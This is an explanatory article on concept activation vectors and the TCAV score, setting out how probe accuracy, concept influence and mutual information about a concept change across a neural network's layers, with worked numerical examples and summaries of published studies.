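# Concept activation vectors and how concept information changes across the layers of a neural network

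## Networks, layers and human concepts

Concept-based explanation methods describe the inside of a trained neural network in terms that people choose. The network's raw inner state is a list of thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A concept-based method starts with a named property, such as "striped" or "past tense", and examples with and without it, then looks for traces of the property in the numbers. The best-known tool is the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the space of these numbers that points towards the concept. Researchers compute a separate CAV for each layer of the network, and their results disagree about how concept information changes across layers. In some results it rises towards the output, in some it falls, and in others it rises and then falls. They disagree partly because researchers use "concept information" to mean several different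 quantities.

### A network as a chain of layers

A neural network turns an input into an output in a sequence of steps called layers. In an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is one score per class. The first layer computes new numbers from the pixels, and each later layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it. The numbers a layer produces for one input are called the layer's activations. A layer's *m* activations form a vector, which is a point in *m*-dimensional space, so every image has a location in each layer's space. Two zebra photographs may be far apart at layer 2 and close together at layer 10.

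Splitting a network after any layer gives two functions, *g* for the layers up to the split and *h* for the layers after it. The network's output for an input *x* is then *h*(*g*(*x*)). Some measurements use only the activations *g*(*x*), while others test how the remaining layers, *h*, respond to those activations.

A class's logit is its score before any conversion into a probability. The penultimate layer is the last layer before the final linear step that produces the logits. The gradient of a logit at a given layer is a list of slopes, one for each activation in that layer. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation rises slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient generally differs between inputs.

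A linear classifier is about the simplest way to sort activations into two groups. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, which gives *w* · *a* + *b*. A positive total means "striped" and a negative total means "not striped". The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a "hyperplane" in more. The weight vector *w* is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. A researcher fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples without changing the network. A classifier fitted to a layer's activations in this way is called a probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

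Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer has only two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and that striped images land near (3, 1) and plain ones near (1, 3). The classifier *a*₁ − *a*₂ separates them without error, and its weight vector, (1, −1), gives the striped direction. Suppose also that the remaining layers compute the zebra logit as 2*a*₁ + *a*₁*a*₂, so the striped image scores 9 and the plain one 5. At the striped image the gradient is (3, 3), so a small rise in either activation lifts the logit by about three times that amount. A small step in the striped direction raises *a*₁ and lowers *a*₂ equally, so the two effects cancel and the logit stays almost unchanged, even though the layer separates the two kinds of image perfectly and the striped image scores higher.

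Layers are numbered from the input, and "deeper" here means nearer the output. This is the more common usage, and Alain and Bengio follow it. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) use the word in the opposite sense in *E-TCAV*, which presents a method for speeding up concept measurements. They compare other layers with the penultimate layer and find that agreement falls "as we go deeper in the network", meaning towards the input. Results from papers that use "deeper" their way are reworded below to match the usage here.

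### What a layer holds

Image networks and language models organise the activations in a layer differently. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, arranges its activations on a grid that corresponds roughly to the picture. At each grid position, the layer stores one number per channel, which measures how strongly a pattern learned in training occurs there. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the input is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Partway through, the grid is 28 by 28 with 512 channels, and at the end it is 7 by 7 with 2,048 channels. Later layers therefore have fewer positions, but each position draws on a larger part of the picture and has channels for more patterns.

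There is more than one way to turn this block of numbers into the vector that a linear classifier needs. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced CAVs, flattens the whole block, which gives 401,408 activations for the 28 by 28 grid. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the grid and kept one number per channel, 512 in this case. The flattened vector still records where in the picture the stripes are, while the pooled one mostly records whether there are any, so two studies of the "same layer" may have used rather different vectors.

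A transformer, the design behind current language models, first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds one vector per token, of the same length at every layer. Each layer computes something and adds the result to what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the step, with some normalisation left out, as

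new vectors = old vectors + attention output + MLP output

where attention moves information between tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. The running total has the name "residual stream". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: whatever one layer writes stays available to all later ones unless some layer deletes it. They saw hints that deletion does happen, in components that seem to read a piece of information and write its negative.

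In a plain convolutional network, each layer replaces the previous layer's activations, so a property persists only if the next layer preserves it. In a transformer, each block adds its output to its input, so properties persist by default. ResNet-50 falls between the two, because its blocks also add their outputs to their inputs, but it applies non-linear functions to the sums and shrinks the spatial grid in later stages.

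For a language model, a question such as "does layer 10 represent the past tense?" is incomplete unless it specifies the token. The same is true for vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and treat each one as a token.

### What concepts add to a map of pixels

The older and more common way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance for the prediction. In the basic version, importance is the derivative of the class logit with respect to that pixel. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) observe in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that most surveys of explanation methods dealt almost entirely with such maps.

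A map of this kind shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image of a Northern Flicker, where the map highlights the bird's black eye and a red stripe on its head. The map is the same whether the colour, the shape or both mattered. Similarly, if a map for the zebra classifier highlights the animal's flank, the classifier could have used the stripes, the black-and-white contrast or the horse-like outline.

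Kim and colleagues add two objections to saliency maps. Each map covers only one picture, so drawing a conclusion about zebras in general means looking through many maps and forming an impression. Users also cannot choose which concept a map picks up. The researchers then tested whether people can read such maps correctly. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them false, and then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people recruited online looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The trial covered only two kinds of map and two networks, so the result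 may not hold for other maps.

With a concept-based method, the user chooses a concept to test and collects examples of it, such as pictures of striped things for "stripes". The concept need not be among the network's classes or in its training data, and the network needs no retraining. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues gathered 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, which was enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the class than the other concepts they tried.

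The method looks for the concept in the whole activation vector rather than in single neurons because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

The original concept score describes a class as a whole, so it can neither explain a single prediction nor locate the concept in the image. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) combines concepts with saliency maps to address this. The methods described here also treat a concept as a property that a person has chosen and defined by examples, so they find only what someone thought to look for. Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as any distinct and reusable unit of information, and allow that networks may contain concepts for which people have no word. These methods cannot search for such concepts.

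### Four readings of one question

Whether "striped" is more present at layer 10 of the zebra classifier than at layer 2 depends on what "more present" means. The phrase could mean at least four things, and the answer can be different for each, even in the same network.

In the most literal sense, a layer contains information about stripes if someone with unlimited skill could tell from its activations whether the image has stripes. In this sense, layer 10 can never contain more information than layer 2, because anyone with layer 2's activations could compute layer 10's by running the layers in between. Alain and Bengio state the general rule that a network never adds new information on the way forward, so the raw pixels contain at least as much as any layer. The rule applies to whole layers, though, and many studies measure only part of one. A single token's vector can gain information with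 depth because attention brings it in from other tokens, and a single position on a convolutional grid can also gain information.

When people ask whether a layer contains information about a concept, they usually mean whether a simple classifier can read it, and depth can help with this. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw computer code for the scene. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person about to be eaten by the lion. Pixels similarly contain information about stripes in a form that is hard to use. Stripes can appear anywhere in a picture, at any angle and with dark and light in either order, so no fixed weighting of pixel values will detect them all. If a later channel responds to stripes wherever they are, a linear classifier may be enough. Readability also comes in degrees. *A Survey on the Linear Representation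 Hypothesis* (2026), which covers the idea that networks encode concepts as directions, distinguishes between whether information is present, whether a linear classifier can extract it, and how complex a classifier is needed to do so.

Both of these readings concern only the activations. A concept can also be *influential* on the output, for example if moving the activations at layer 10 slightly in the striped direction would raise the zebra logit. The TCAV score measures the share of a class's images for which such a move would raise the class's logit. In the toy case above, stripes were perfectly readable but had no influence at the striped image. Influence can also change sign between layers. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), the concept "cross" has a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at another.

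The last reading is that the network uses the information at that layer when it classifies actual images. Use differs from influence, which is the response to a small push chosen by the experimenter, perhaps in a direction that no real image would move the activations. Researchers can test for use by removing or swapping the information and checking whether the output changes as expected. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and compare it to a finding from neuroscience. Researchers can decode what category of thing a person is seeing from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

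Within one network, a probe can read a concept poorly at layers where it affects the output and well at layers where it does not. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. They took the activations of one shape's patch from a picture with two shapes and copied them into the matching patch of a picture with one shape. At the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, even though the patch showed the same shape in both pictures. Linear probes recovered the count from such patches poorly at those layers. At the final layers, the probes were right more than 90% of the time, but copying the activations did not change the answer. This is one small model on artificial pictures, and the copying test covered only 20 pairs, so the result is weak evidence of how common the pattern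 is, but it does show that probe accuracy cannot stand in for a test of whether the network uses the information.

Papers seldom use separate terms for the four. *FastCAV* (2025) counts a concept as "learned" after a layer if a classifier can separate its images from random ones there, which is a test of readability. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) plots probe accuracy by layer, calls it "concept presence", and finds the concept "snakes" missing from the very early layers. In the literal sense the concept must be present there, because later layers get their information from earlier ones. Aslam and colleagues also describe concepts as present at some layers and absent at others, but they base this on TCAV scores, so by "present" they mean influential. Two such papers could therefore both be right about the same zebra classifier even if one reported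 that the presence of "striped" rises with depth and the other that it falls.

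## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues devised testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to measure a concept at a chosen layer. It yields a measure of readability, the CAV accuracy, and a measure of influence, the TCAV score. Both depend on the same vector, so how a researcher finds that vector affects both measures.

### From examples to a direction

The researcher first collects two sets of inputs. For "striped", these might be 50 photographs of striped objects and 50 photographs picked at random. The researcher runs each photograph through the trained network and records the activations at one layer, then fits a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart using only these activations. The classifier's weight vector *w* points to the striped side of the boundary. Dividing *w* by its length gives the CAV, a vector *v* of length 1.

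The sets can be fairly small. In tests on three image networks, *FastCAV* found that accuracy stayed high with more than 60 examples, and it recommends at least 60 per concept. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show that a CAV can depend strongly on the random negative examples, which are chosen rather arbitrarily, and they demonstrate an attack that exploits this dependence. For example, if the striped examples are close-ups of fabric and the random ones are holiday snapshots, a classifier can separate them by fabric as well as by stripes.

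One way to inspect a CAV is to rank other images by how closely their activations align with it. Kim and colleagues ranked a collection of striped images using a CAV for "CEO". The top three were all pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits and ties.

### From a direction to a score

The conceptual sensitivity of an image *x* is the rate at which a class's logit changes as the activations move along the CAV. As before, *g* stands for the layers up to the chosen one. If *h*ₖ is the function by which the later layers compute the logit of class *k*, then

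*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*ₖ(*g*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*ₖ(*g*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*ₖ(*g*(*x*)) · *v*

The middle expression is the change in the logit after a tiny step of size ε along the CAV, divided by ε. The expression on the right gives the same number without taking the step, by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adding up the products.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this sensitivity is positive:

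TCAV score = (number of images *x* in class *k* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in class *k*)

The TCAV score is computed on ordinary images of a class, such as zebras, not on the examples that defined the concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains four zebra images.

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Calculation | Conceptual sensitivity |
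|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) | −0.5 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) | 0.4 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. An image's activations affect the score only through the gradient, which usually differs from image to image. At the penultimate layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1, as Aslam and colleagues prove.

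A derivative describes the effect of only a very small step. In the earlier toy network, the zebra logit is 2*a*₁ + *a*₁*a*₂. Its sensitivity to stripes at the striped image (3, 1) is zero, but moving further in the striped direction, to (4, 0), lowers the logit from 9 to 8. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) avoids this problem by shifting the activations a finite distance along the CAV and measuring how the prediction changes.

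### What the sign leaves out

A TCAV score of 3/4 means that a small push towards stripes would raise the zebra logit for three images in four, regardless of the size of the increase. It does not mean that stripes account for three quarters of the logit. If the three positive sensitivities in the table were 0.001 each, the score would still be 3/4, but the average sensitivity would fall from 0.175 to about −0.12. Kim and colleagues note that another measure could take the sizes into account, and Captum, a software library for interpreting neural networks, offers both kinds of measure.

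Because the score counts signs, it can also change abruptly when the CAV changes slightly. Rotating the CAV in the example by about 16 degrees, to (0.8, 0.6), changes the sensitivities to 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and 1.0. The average sensitivity doubles to 0.35, while the TCAV score drops from 3/4 to 1/2. A sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a strongly negative one, so a class with no sensitivity to the concept scores 0.

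In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) remove the jump at zero by replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve. In the version they consider the most principled, each image contributes Φ(*S*/τ). Here τ is the standard deviation of the image's sensitivity across CAVs fitted to different samples, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. If τ were 0.2 for all four zebra images, they would contribute about 1.00, 0.84, 0.01 and 0.98, for a score of 0.71. Under the paper's assumptions, each contribution is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive. The smooth score therefore measures confidence in the sign and, like the plain count, does not measure the size of the effect. With more examples, τ shrinks and the score moves back towards the plain count.

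### Testing against chance

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both are random, and any CAV yields a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept examples and a fresh random set each time. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the scores. The null hypothesis is that the average score is 0.5, because a meaningless direction should raise the logit about as often as it lowers it. They also halve the significance threshold as a Bonferroni correction for testing more than one hypothesis. For the zebra class, a high score for "dotted" at one of the middle layers failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important texture.

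Others have used far fewer repetitions. Aslam and colleagues fit 30 CAVs per concept, and an example in the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* uses ten random sets of 50 images. The number of repetitions affects which scores pass the test. Suppose the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 500 runs the standard error is about 0.009, so 0.53 is more than three standard errors above 0.5 and passes easily. Over ten runs the standard error is about 0.063, and the same average is indistinguishable from chance.

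A significant result shows that the influence has a consistent sign, but it may still be small. The test also cannot detect a flaw in the concept examples, because every run uses the same ones.

The test can also compare two sets of scores. Captum's example uses a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It defines the concept "positive adjectives" by short phrases such as "so good", and trains five classifiers, each to separate these phrases from a different neutral set taken from poems. The t-test compares the five scores for the adjectives with the five for the neutral sets. Both groups of scores come from the same five classifiers, so the neutral sets are not an independent baseline. The example also uses only three positive sentences, so each score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

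### Relative CAVs

Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often have CAVs that point in partly the same direction, so moving an activation towards one also moves it towards the other. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues train the classifier to separate examples of one concept from examples of the other, rather than from random pictures, and call the resulting vector a relative CAV. With three textures, they train it to separate striped examples from a pooled set of dotted and meshed ones.

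A relative score depends on both concepts, so it can't be read like an ordinary score. If "striped" scores 0.9 against "dotted" for the zebra class, then a small move away from dots and towards stripes would raise the zebra logit for 90% of zebra images. This could be because stripes raise the logit, dots lower it, or both. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. One concept will then look important whenever the other looks unimportant, even if the network hardly responds to either.

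Many of the best-known TCAV results are relative, meaning that each score depends on the other concepts in the same test. In two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found high scores for "red" in the class "fire engine", "striped" in "zebra" and "female" in "apron". The apron result suggests a bias in the network, but it describes "female" only in comparison with the other concepts tested.

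### Two numbers for each layer

CAV accuracy and the TCAV score use different images and different parts of the network. They are easy to confuse because both range from 0 to 1 and have a neutral value of 0.5.

| | CAV accuracy | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether a linear classifier can read the concept | Whether a push towards the concept raises a class's logit |
| Images | New examples with and without the concept | Images of one class |
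| Layers that affect it | Those up to the chosen layer | All layers |
| Meaning of 0.5 | The classifier does no better than guessing, if the sets are equal in size | The concept has no consistent influence |
| Meaning of a value near 0 | The classifier is nearly always wrong, which is rare | The push fails to raise the logit for nearly every image, usually because it lowers it |

Retraining only the layers after layer 5 would not change the activations at layer 5, so the CAV and its accuracy would also stay the same. But the TCAV score at layer 5 could change to any value, because the gradient depends on the retrained layers. A rise in CAV accuracy between two layers therefore gives no reason to expect a rise in the TCAV score. Schnoor and colleagues make the same distinction in *α-TCAV*, where accuracy shows whether the network encodes a concept and sensitivity shows whether the prediction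 uses it. However, a derivative measures only influence, not use in the stricter sense described earlier.

A classifier that does no better than chance still has a weight vector, which produces a meaningless TCAV score. It is therefore sensible to check the classifier's accuracy before interpreting the score. In one experiment, Aslam and colleagues list only scores whose CAVs were more than 75% accurate.

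### A test with approximate ground truth

For most networks nobody knows how much a concept matters, so there is nothing to check a TCAV score against. Kim and colleagues built a case where they roughly knew the answer, using the pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. They trained four networks, each with a different share of false captions. In one training set every caption matched its picture, and in another a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced 30% of the correct captions.

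The researchers compared the TCAV scores with each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which stays high only if the network can rely on the picture. They computed one CAV for each class's pictures and another for its captions, using captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels as examples for the caption CAV. For cabs, all four networks classified well without captions and had high TCAV scores for the picture. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture rose with the share of false captions.

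This is good evidence that the score can track what a network has learned, but it comes from four networks and two reported classes. The ground truth is also approximate, because accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify the image alone but doesn't measure how much the caption contributed when both were present.

The saliency-map trial described earlier, in which 50 people were right 52% of the time, used two of these networks. Each person judged maps from a single network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or picked the wrong one as more important. When one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other did not. Nobody in the trial saw TCAV scores, so the results show a weakness in the maps, but not that people would interpret TCAV scores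 any better.

Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. At level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores. At level 1, aneurysms had a fairly high score, although they point to a more serious level. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, which fits this score. That is encouraging, but it does not prove that aneurysms caused the error.

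### Other ways to find the direction

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original TCAV software fits a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default. An SVM places the boundary so that the gap between the two sets is as wide as possible, so the examples closest to the boundary determine where it lies. Logistic regression, the other common choice, converts *w* · *a* + *b* into a probability and adjusts the weights so that the labelled examples receive high probabilities for their own labels.

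When a layer has far more activations than there are training examples, many different directions separate the examples perfectly. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object at a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Logistic regression separated the training images without error in all 148 cases. When the training examples are perfectly separable and the fitting procedure doesn't penalise large weights, scaling up the weights of a separating solution always improves the fit, so there is no best solution. The direction then depends on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, moves towards the same widest-gap direction as an SVM, whereas Adam ends up with noticeably different weights.

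A simpler approach is to subtract one average from the other:

*v* ∝ (mean activations of the concept examples) − (mean activations of the random examples)

In his master's dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) compared this "difference of means" with other ways of finding CAVs. It gave the most stable TCAV scores and was the most robust when he removed training examples or added noisy ones. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) reached the same formula by predicting each activation from the label, whereas an ordinary classifier predicts the label from the activations. With binary labels, their method gives the difference of means. They named it Pattern-CAV, and Aslam and colleagues call it SignalCAV.

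The two kinds of CAV can give different sensitivities even when both are free of sampling error. Suppose that *a*₂ records how bright a picture is and that *a*₁ records the brightness plus 1 if the picture has stripes. Brightness varies widely and is unrelated to stripes. The best classifier then uses *a*₁ − *a*₂, which cancels the brightness, and its CAV is about (0.71, −0.71). But adding stripes to a picture raises *a*₁ and leaves *a*₂ unchanged, so stripes move the activations in the direction (1, 0). The difference of means finds that direction because brightness averages out. Now suppose the zebra logit falls as *a*₂ rises and does not depend on *a*₁, so its gradient is (0, −1). The classifier's CAV gives a sensitivity of 0.71, which suggests that stripes raise the logit, but the correct sensitivity is 0.

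Pahde and colleagues checked this using concepts they could add or remove, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin. They took the resulting change in activations as the concept's true direction. Pattern-CAVs were closer to this direction than SVM-based CAVs at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, although the SVMs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The comparison somewhat favours subtraction, because the true direction was itself a difference between activations.

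They also trained networks on artificial birds in which a single body part, such as the wing or beak, defined each class. A network had to use that part to classify correctly, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. With Pattern-CAVs, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks, but with classifier-based CAVs this was true in only one. The measure did not distinguish scores near 1 from scores near 0, so it would not have revealed a CAV that pointed the wrong way.

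Pahde and colleagues still consider a classifier better for deciding whether a concept is present in an image. Subtracting averages removes brightness from the direction only if brightness is unrelated to the concept. If the striped examples are brighter on average, the direction includes brightness.

*FastCAV* uses nearly the same method. It subtracts the average of all the examples, concept and random together, from the average of the concept examples. The average of all the examples lies on the line between the concept average and the random average, so the result points in the same direction as the difference of means, whatever the sizes of the sets. After scaling to length 1, Pattern-CAV, SignalCAV and FastCAV are the same vector. In the paper's speed comparison, FastCAV was on average 46 times as fast as an SVM, and for ResNet-50 it took about 1 second per CAV instead of 135. *FastCAV*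 also shows that its method and an SVM give the same direction under strong assumptions, mainly that both sets follow bell curves with the same spread in every direction, and that nearly every example counts as one of those closest to the SVM's boundary.

### Why the difference of means varies less

When a researcher keeps the concept examples and draws a new random set, only the second average in the difference of means changes. Because it averages all *N* random images, no single image can move it far, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. An SVM depends on the examples nearest its boundary, and Aslam and colleagues argue that this makes it sensitive to which random images land there. This probably explains only part of the SVM's variability. *FastCAV* finds that in layers with very many activations, a large share of the examples count as nearest. It also points to another cause,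 which is that the usual software fits the SVM from scratch each time with a partly random procedure.

*FastCAV* compared CAVs fitted with 30 different random sets, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones. For ResNet-50, the average cosine similarity between two CAVs for the same concept was 0.82 with its own method and 0.40 (an angle of about 66 degrees) with an SVM, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the two methods had almost the same accuracy, 89% and 87%, so CAVs that classify about equally well can point in very different directions. The concept images stayed the same throughout, so the test does not show how much either method's CAVs would vary with different concept images.

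Steadier CAVs usually give steadier TCAV scores. Aslam and colleagues compared the spread of scores in 13 combinations of network and dataset, and SignalCAV gave a smaller spread than an SVM in 11 of them. In one network trained to recognise blond hair, the score for "necktie" at a late layer was 1.00 in every run with SignalCAV, while with an SVM it averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.40. A steady score can still be wrong, and Aslam and colleagues suspect that the SVM finds the better direction on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

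Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, whether the CAV is computed with logistic regression, an SVM or the difference of means. They find the same in experiments on images, text and tabular data. On tabular data, the difference of means varied least for a given amount of computing time. In most of their settings, though, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as *N* grew. They attribute this to images with sensitivities close to zero, whose signs keep flipping no matter how precise the CAV becomes. For stable scores, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results.

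Schnoor and colleagues, in *α-TCAV*, advise against dividing the examples among several CAVs, because smaller sets make each CAV noisier and pull the average score towards 0.5. Suppose, in their model, that an image's true sensitivity is positive but only a tenth as large as the noise from a single example. A CAV fitted to 500 examples gets the sign right 99% of the time. Ten CAVs fitted to 50 examples each get it right 76% of the time, so the averaged score is about 0.76. They recommend fitting one CAV to all the examples and using the smooth score, which can match the expected value of the averaged score with no more variance. That guarantee assumes normally distributed noise of known size, but in practice researchers have to estimate that size. Dividing the examples also affects comparisons between studies, because the same network and concept can yield different averaged TCAV scores if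 one team used larger random sets.

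## Information that is present and information that is easy to read

CAV accuracy measures how well a linear classifier, or probe, can read a concept from a layer, not how much information about the concept the layer contains. Mutual information measures that amount, and by the data processing inequality it cannot increase with depth. Probe accuracy often does increase with depth, and a second quantity, usable information, explains how this can happen even though mutual information cannot grow.

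### Counting the bits in a layer

Let *C* be 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest, and let *p* be the share of images that have it. The uncertainty about *C* before anyone looks at the network is its entropy:

*H*(*C*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If half of the images have stripes, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If only one in ten has them, it is 0.47 bits, because "no" is usually the right guess. Now let a reader see the activations *T* of one layer. *H*(*C* | *T*) is the average uncertainty that remains, and the mutual information is the reduction:

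*I*(*C*; *T*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *T*)

Suppose half of the images are striped, and anyone who sees a layer's activations for an image can be either 90% sure that it is striped or 90% sure that it isn't. Seeing the activations reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the layer contains 0.53 bits of information about stripes.

The reader in this definition knows the exact probability of stripes for every possible activation vector, however complicated the pattern. Any reversible transformation of the activations therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) use this property in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. It makes it possible to compare layers whose neurons encode information in completely different ways. They also point out that mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated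 one. For example, encrypting a layer's activations would preserve all their information about stripes.

### Why mutual information cannot grow with depth

The data processing inequality holds that processing data cannot add information about anything. For a concept *C*, an input *X* and layers *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, it gives

*I*(*C*; *X*) ≥ *I*(*C*; *T*₁) ≥ *I*(*C*; *T*₂) ≥ …

This chain holds only if each layer computes its activations from the previous layer alone, *T* stands for the whole layer, and nothing that carries information about the concept enters after the input.

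The proof is short, and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) sets it out for the layers of a network. It starts from what a reader learns by seeing two neighbouring layers together, and counts this in two orders:

*I*(*C*; *T*₁, *T*₂) = *I*(*C*; *T*₁) + *I*(*C*; *T*₂ | *T*₁) = *I*(*C*; *T*₂) + *I*(*C*; *T*₁ | *T*₂)

The term *I*(*C*; *T*₂ | *T*₁) is the information about *C* that layer 2 adds when layer 1 is already known. It is zero because layer 2 is computed from layer 1. This leaves *I*(*C*; *T*₁) = *I*(*C*; *T*₂) + *I*(*C*; *T*₁ | *T*₂). The last term can't be negative, so layer 1 contains at least as much information about *C* as layer 2, and the difference is the information lost in layer 2.

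The same reasoning applies to several layers at once. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), which analyses models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, proves that a set of layers contains exactly as much information as the earliest layer in the set. An unlimited reader can learn no more from layers 4, 8 and 12 than from layer 4 alone. The inequality still holds when there is random noise inside the network, as long as the noise is independent of the concept.

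### Where the premises fail

In ResNet-50, a skip connection carries a copy of each block's input past a short branch of convolutions and adds it to the branch's output. The block's output depends only on the block's input, so the inequality holds from one block to the next, but it can fail inside the branch. Suppose the middle layer of a branch produced zeros for every image. That layer would contain 0 bits about stripes, yet the block's output could contain the full bit, because the copy went around the branch. A plot with one point per convolution would show the information disappearing and then returning. Restoring the inequality requires counting the copy as part of each layer it bypasses. Likewise, in transformers, the residual stream after each block satisfies the inequality, but the activations inside an MLP, measured alone, may not.

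Skip connections also make information loss less likely. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that they tend to inhibit the compression of information as it passes through a transformer, which fits with findings that even late layers contain very rich information.

A later layer can also gain information that earlier layers lacked if the network has a second input. Some image generators, for example, feed the text prompt into many of their layers. If the prompt contains the word "striped", the information about stripes can jump where the prompt enters. An ordinary image classifier does not have this problem because its only input is the image.

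By far the most common departure is to measure only part of a layer. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) measured how much information each neuron carries about an image's class. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), 50 times for each setting, and a larger network on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each neuron, they recorded only whether its output was above a threshold, and calculated the mutual information between this one bit and the class. On digits and clothing, neurons in the second hidden layer were more informative than those in the first. On the photographs, the trend was weak, with a small increase from the second to the fourth hidden layer.

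The total information in a layer cannot have risen with depth in these networks. Amjad and colleagues conclude that neurons in deeper layers share more of their information with one another. Identifying the class takes many neurons together in early layers, while single neurons in later layers carry much of the information about it. If twenty neurons each carry the same 0.3 bits, they carry only 0.3 bits together, so the average per neuron can rise while the total falls.

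Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing such figures across layers, and they have evidence that doing so is misleading. Within a single layer, the more informative neurons tended to matter more for accuracy, at least in networks with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. But when they ranked the neurons from both hidden layers of a digit-recognition network together, removing the least informative ones reduced accuracy more than removing neurons at random. This is probably because most of the least informative neurons were in the first layer, where neurons matter as a group.

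The vector for a single token in a language model can gain information through attention. In the sentences "The key got lost" and "The keys got lost", the vector for "lost" is the same in both before the first layer, so it contains no information about whether the subject is plural, although the vectors of all the tokens together contain that information from the start. Pooled channels in an image network can also gain information, because a layer computes its activations from the full grid of the previous layer, not from the pooled averages.

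### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly worthless to everyone else. Decrypting a message doesn't increase its mutual information with the plans, but it makes the message far more useful to readers with limited computing power.

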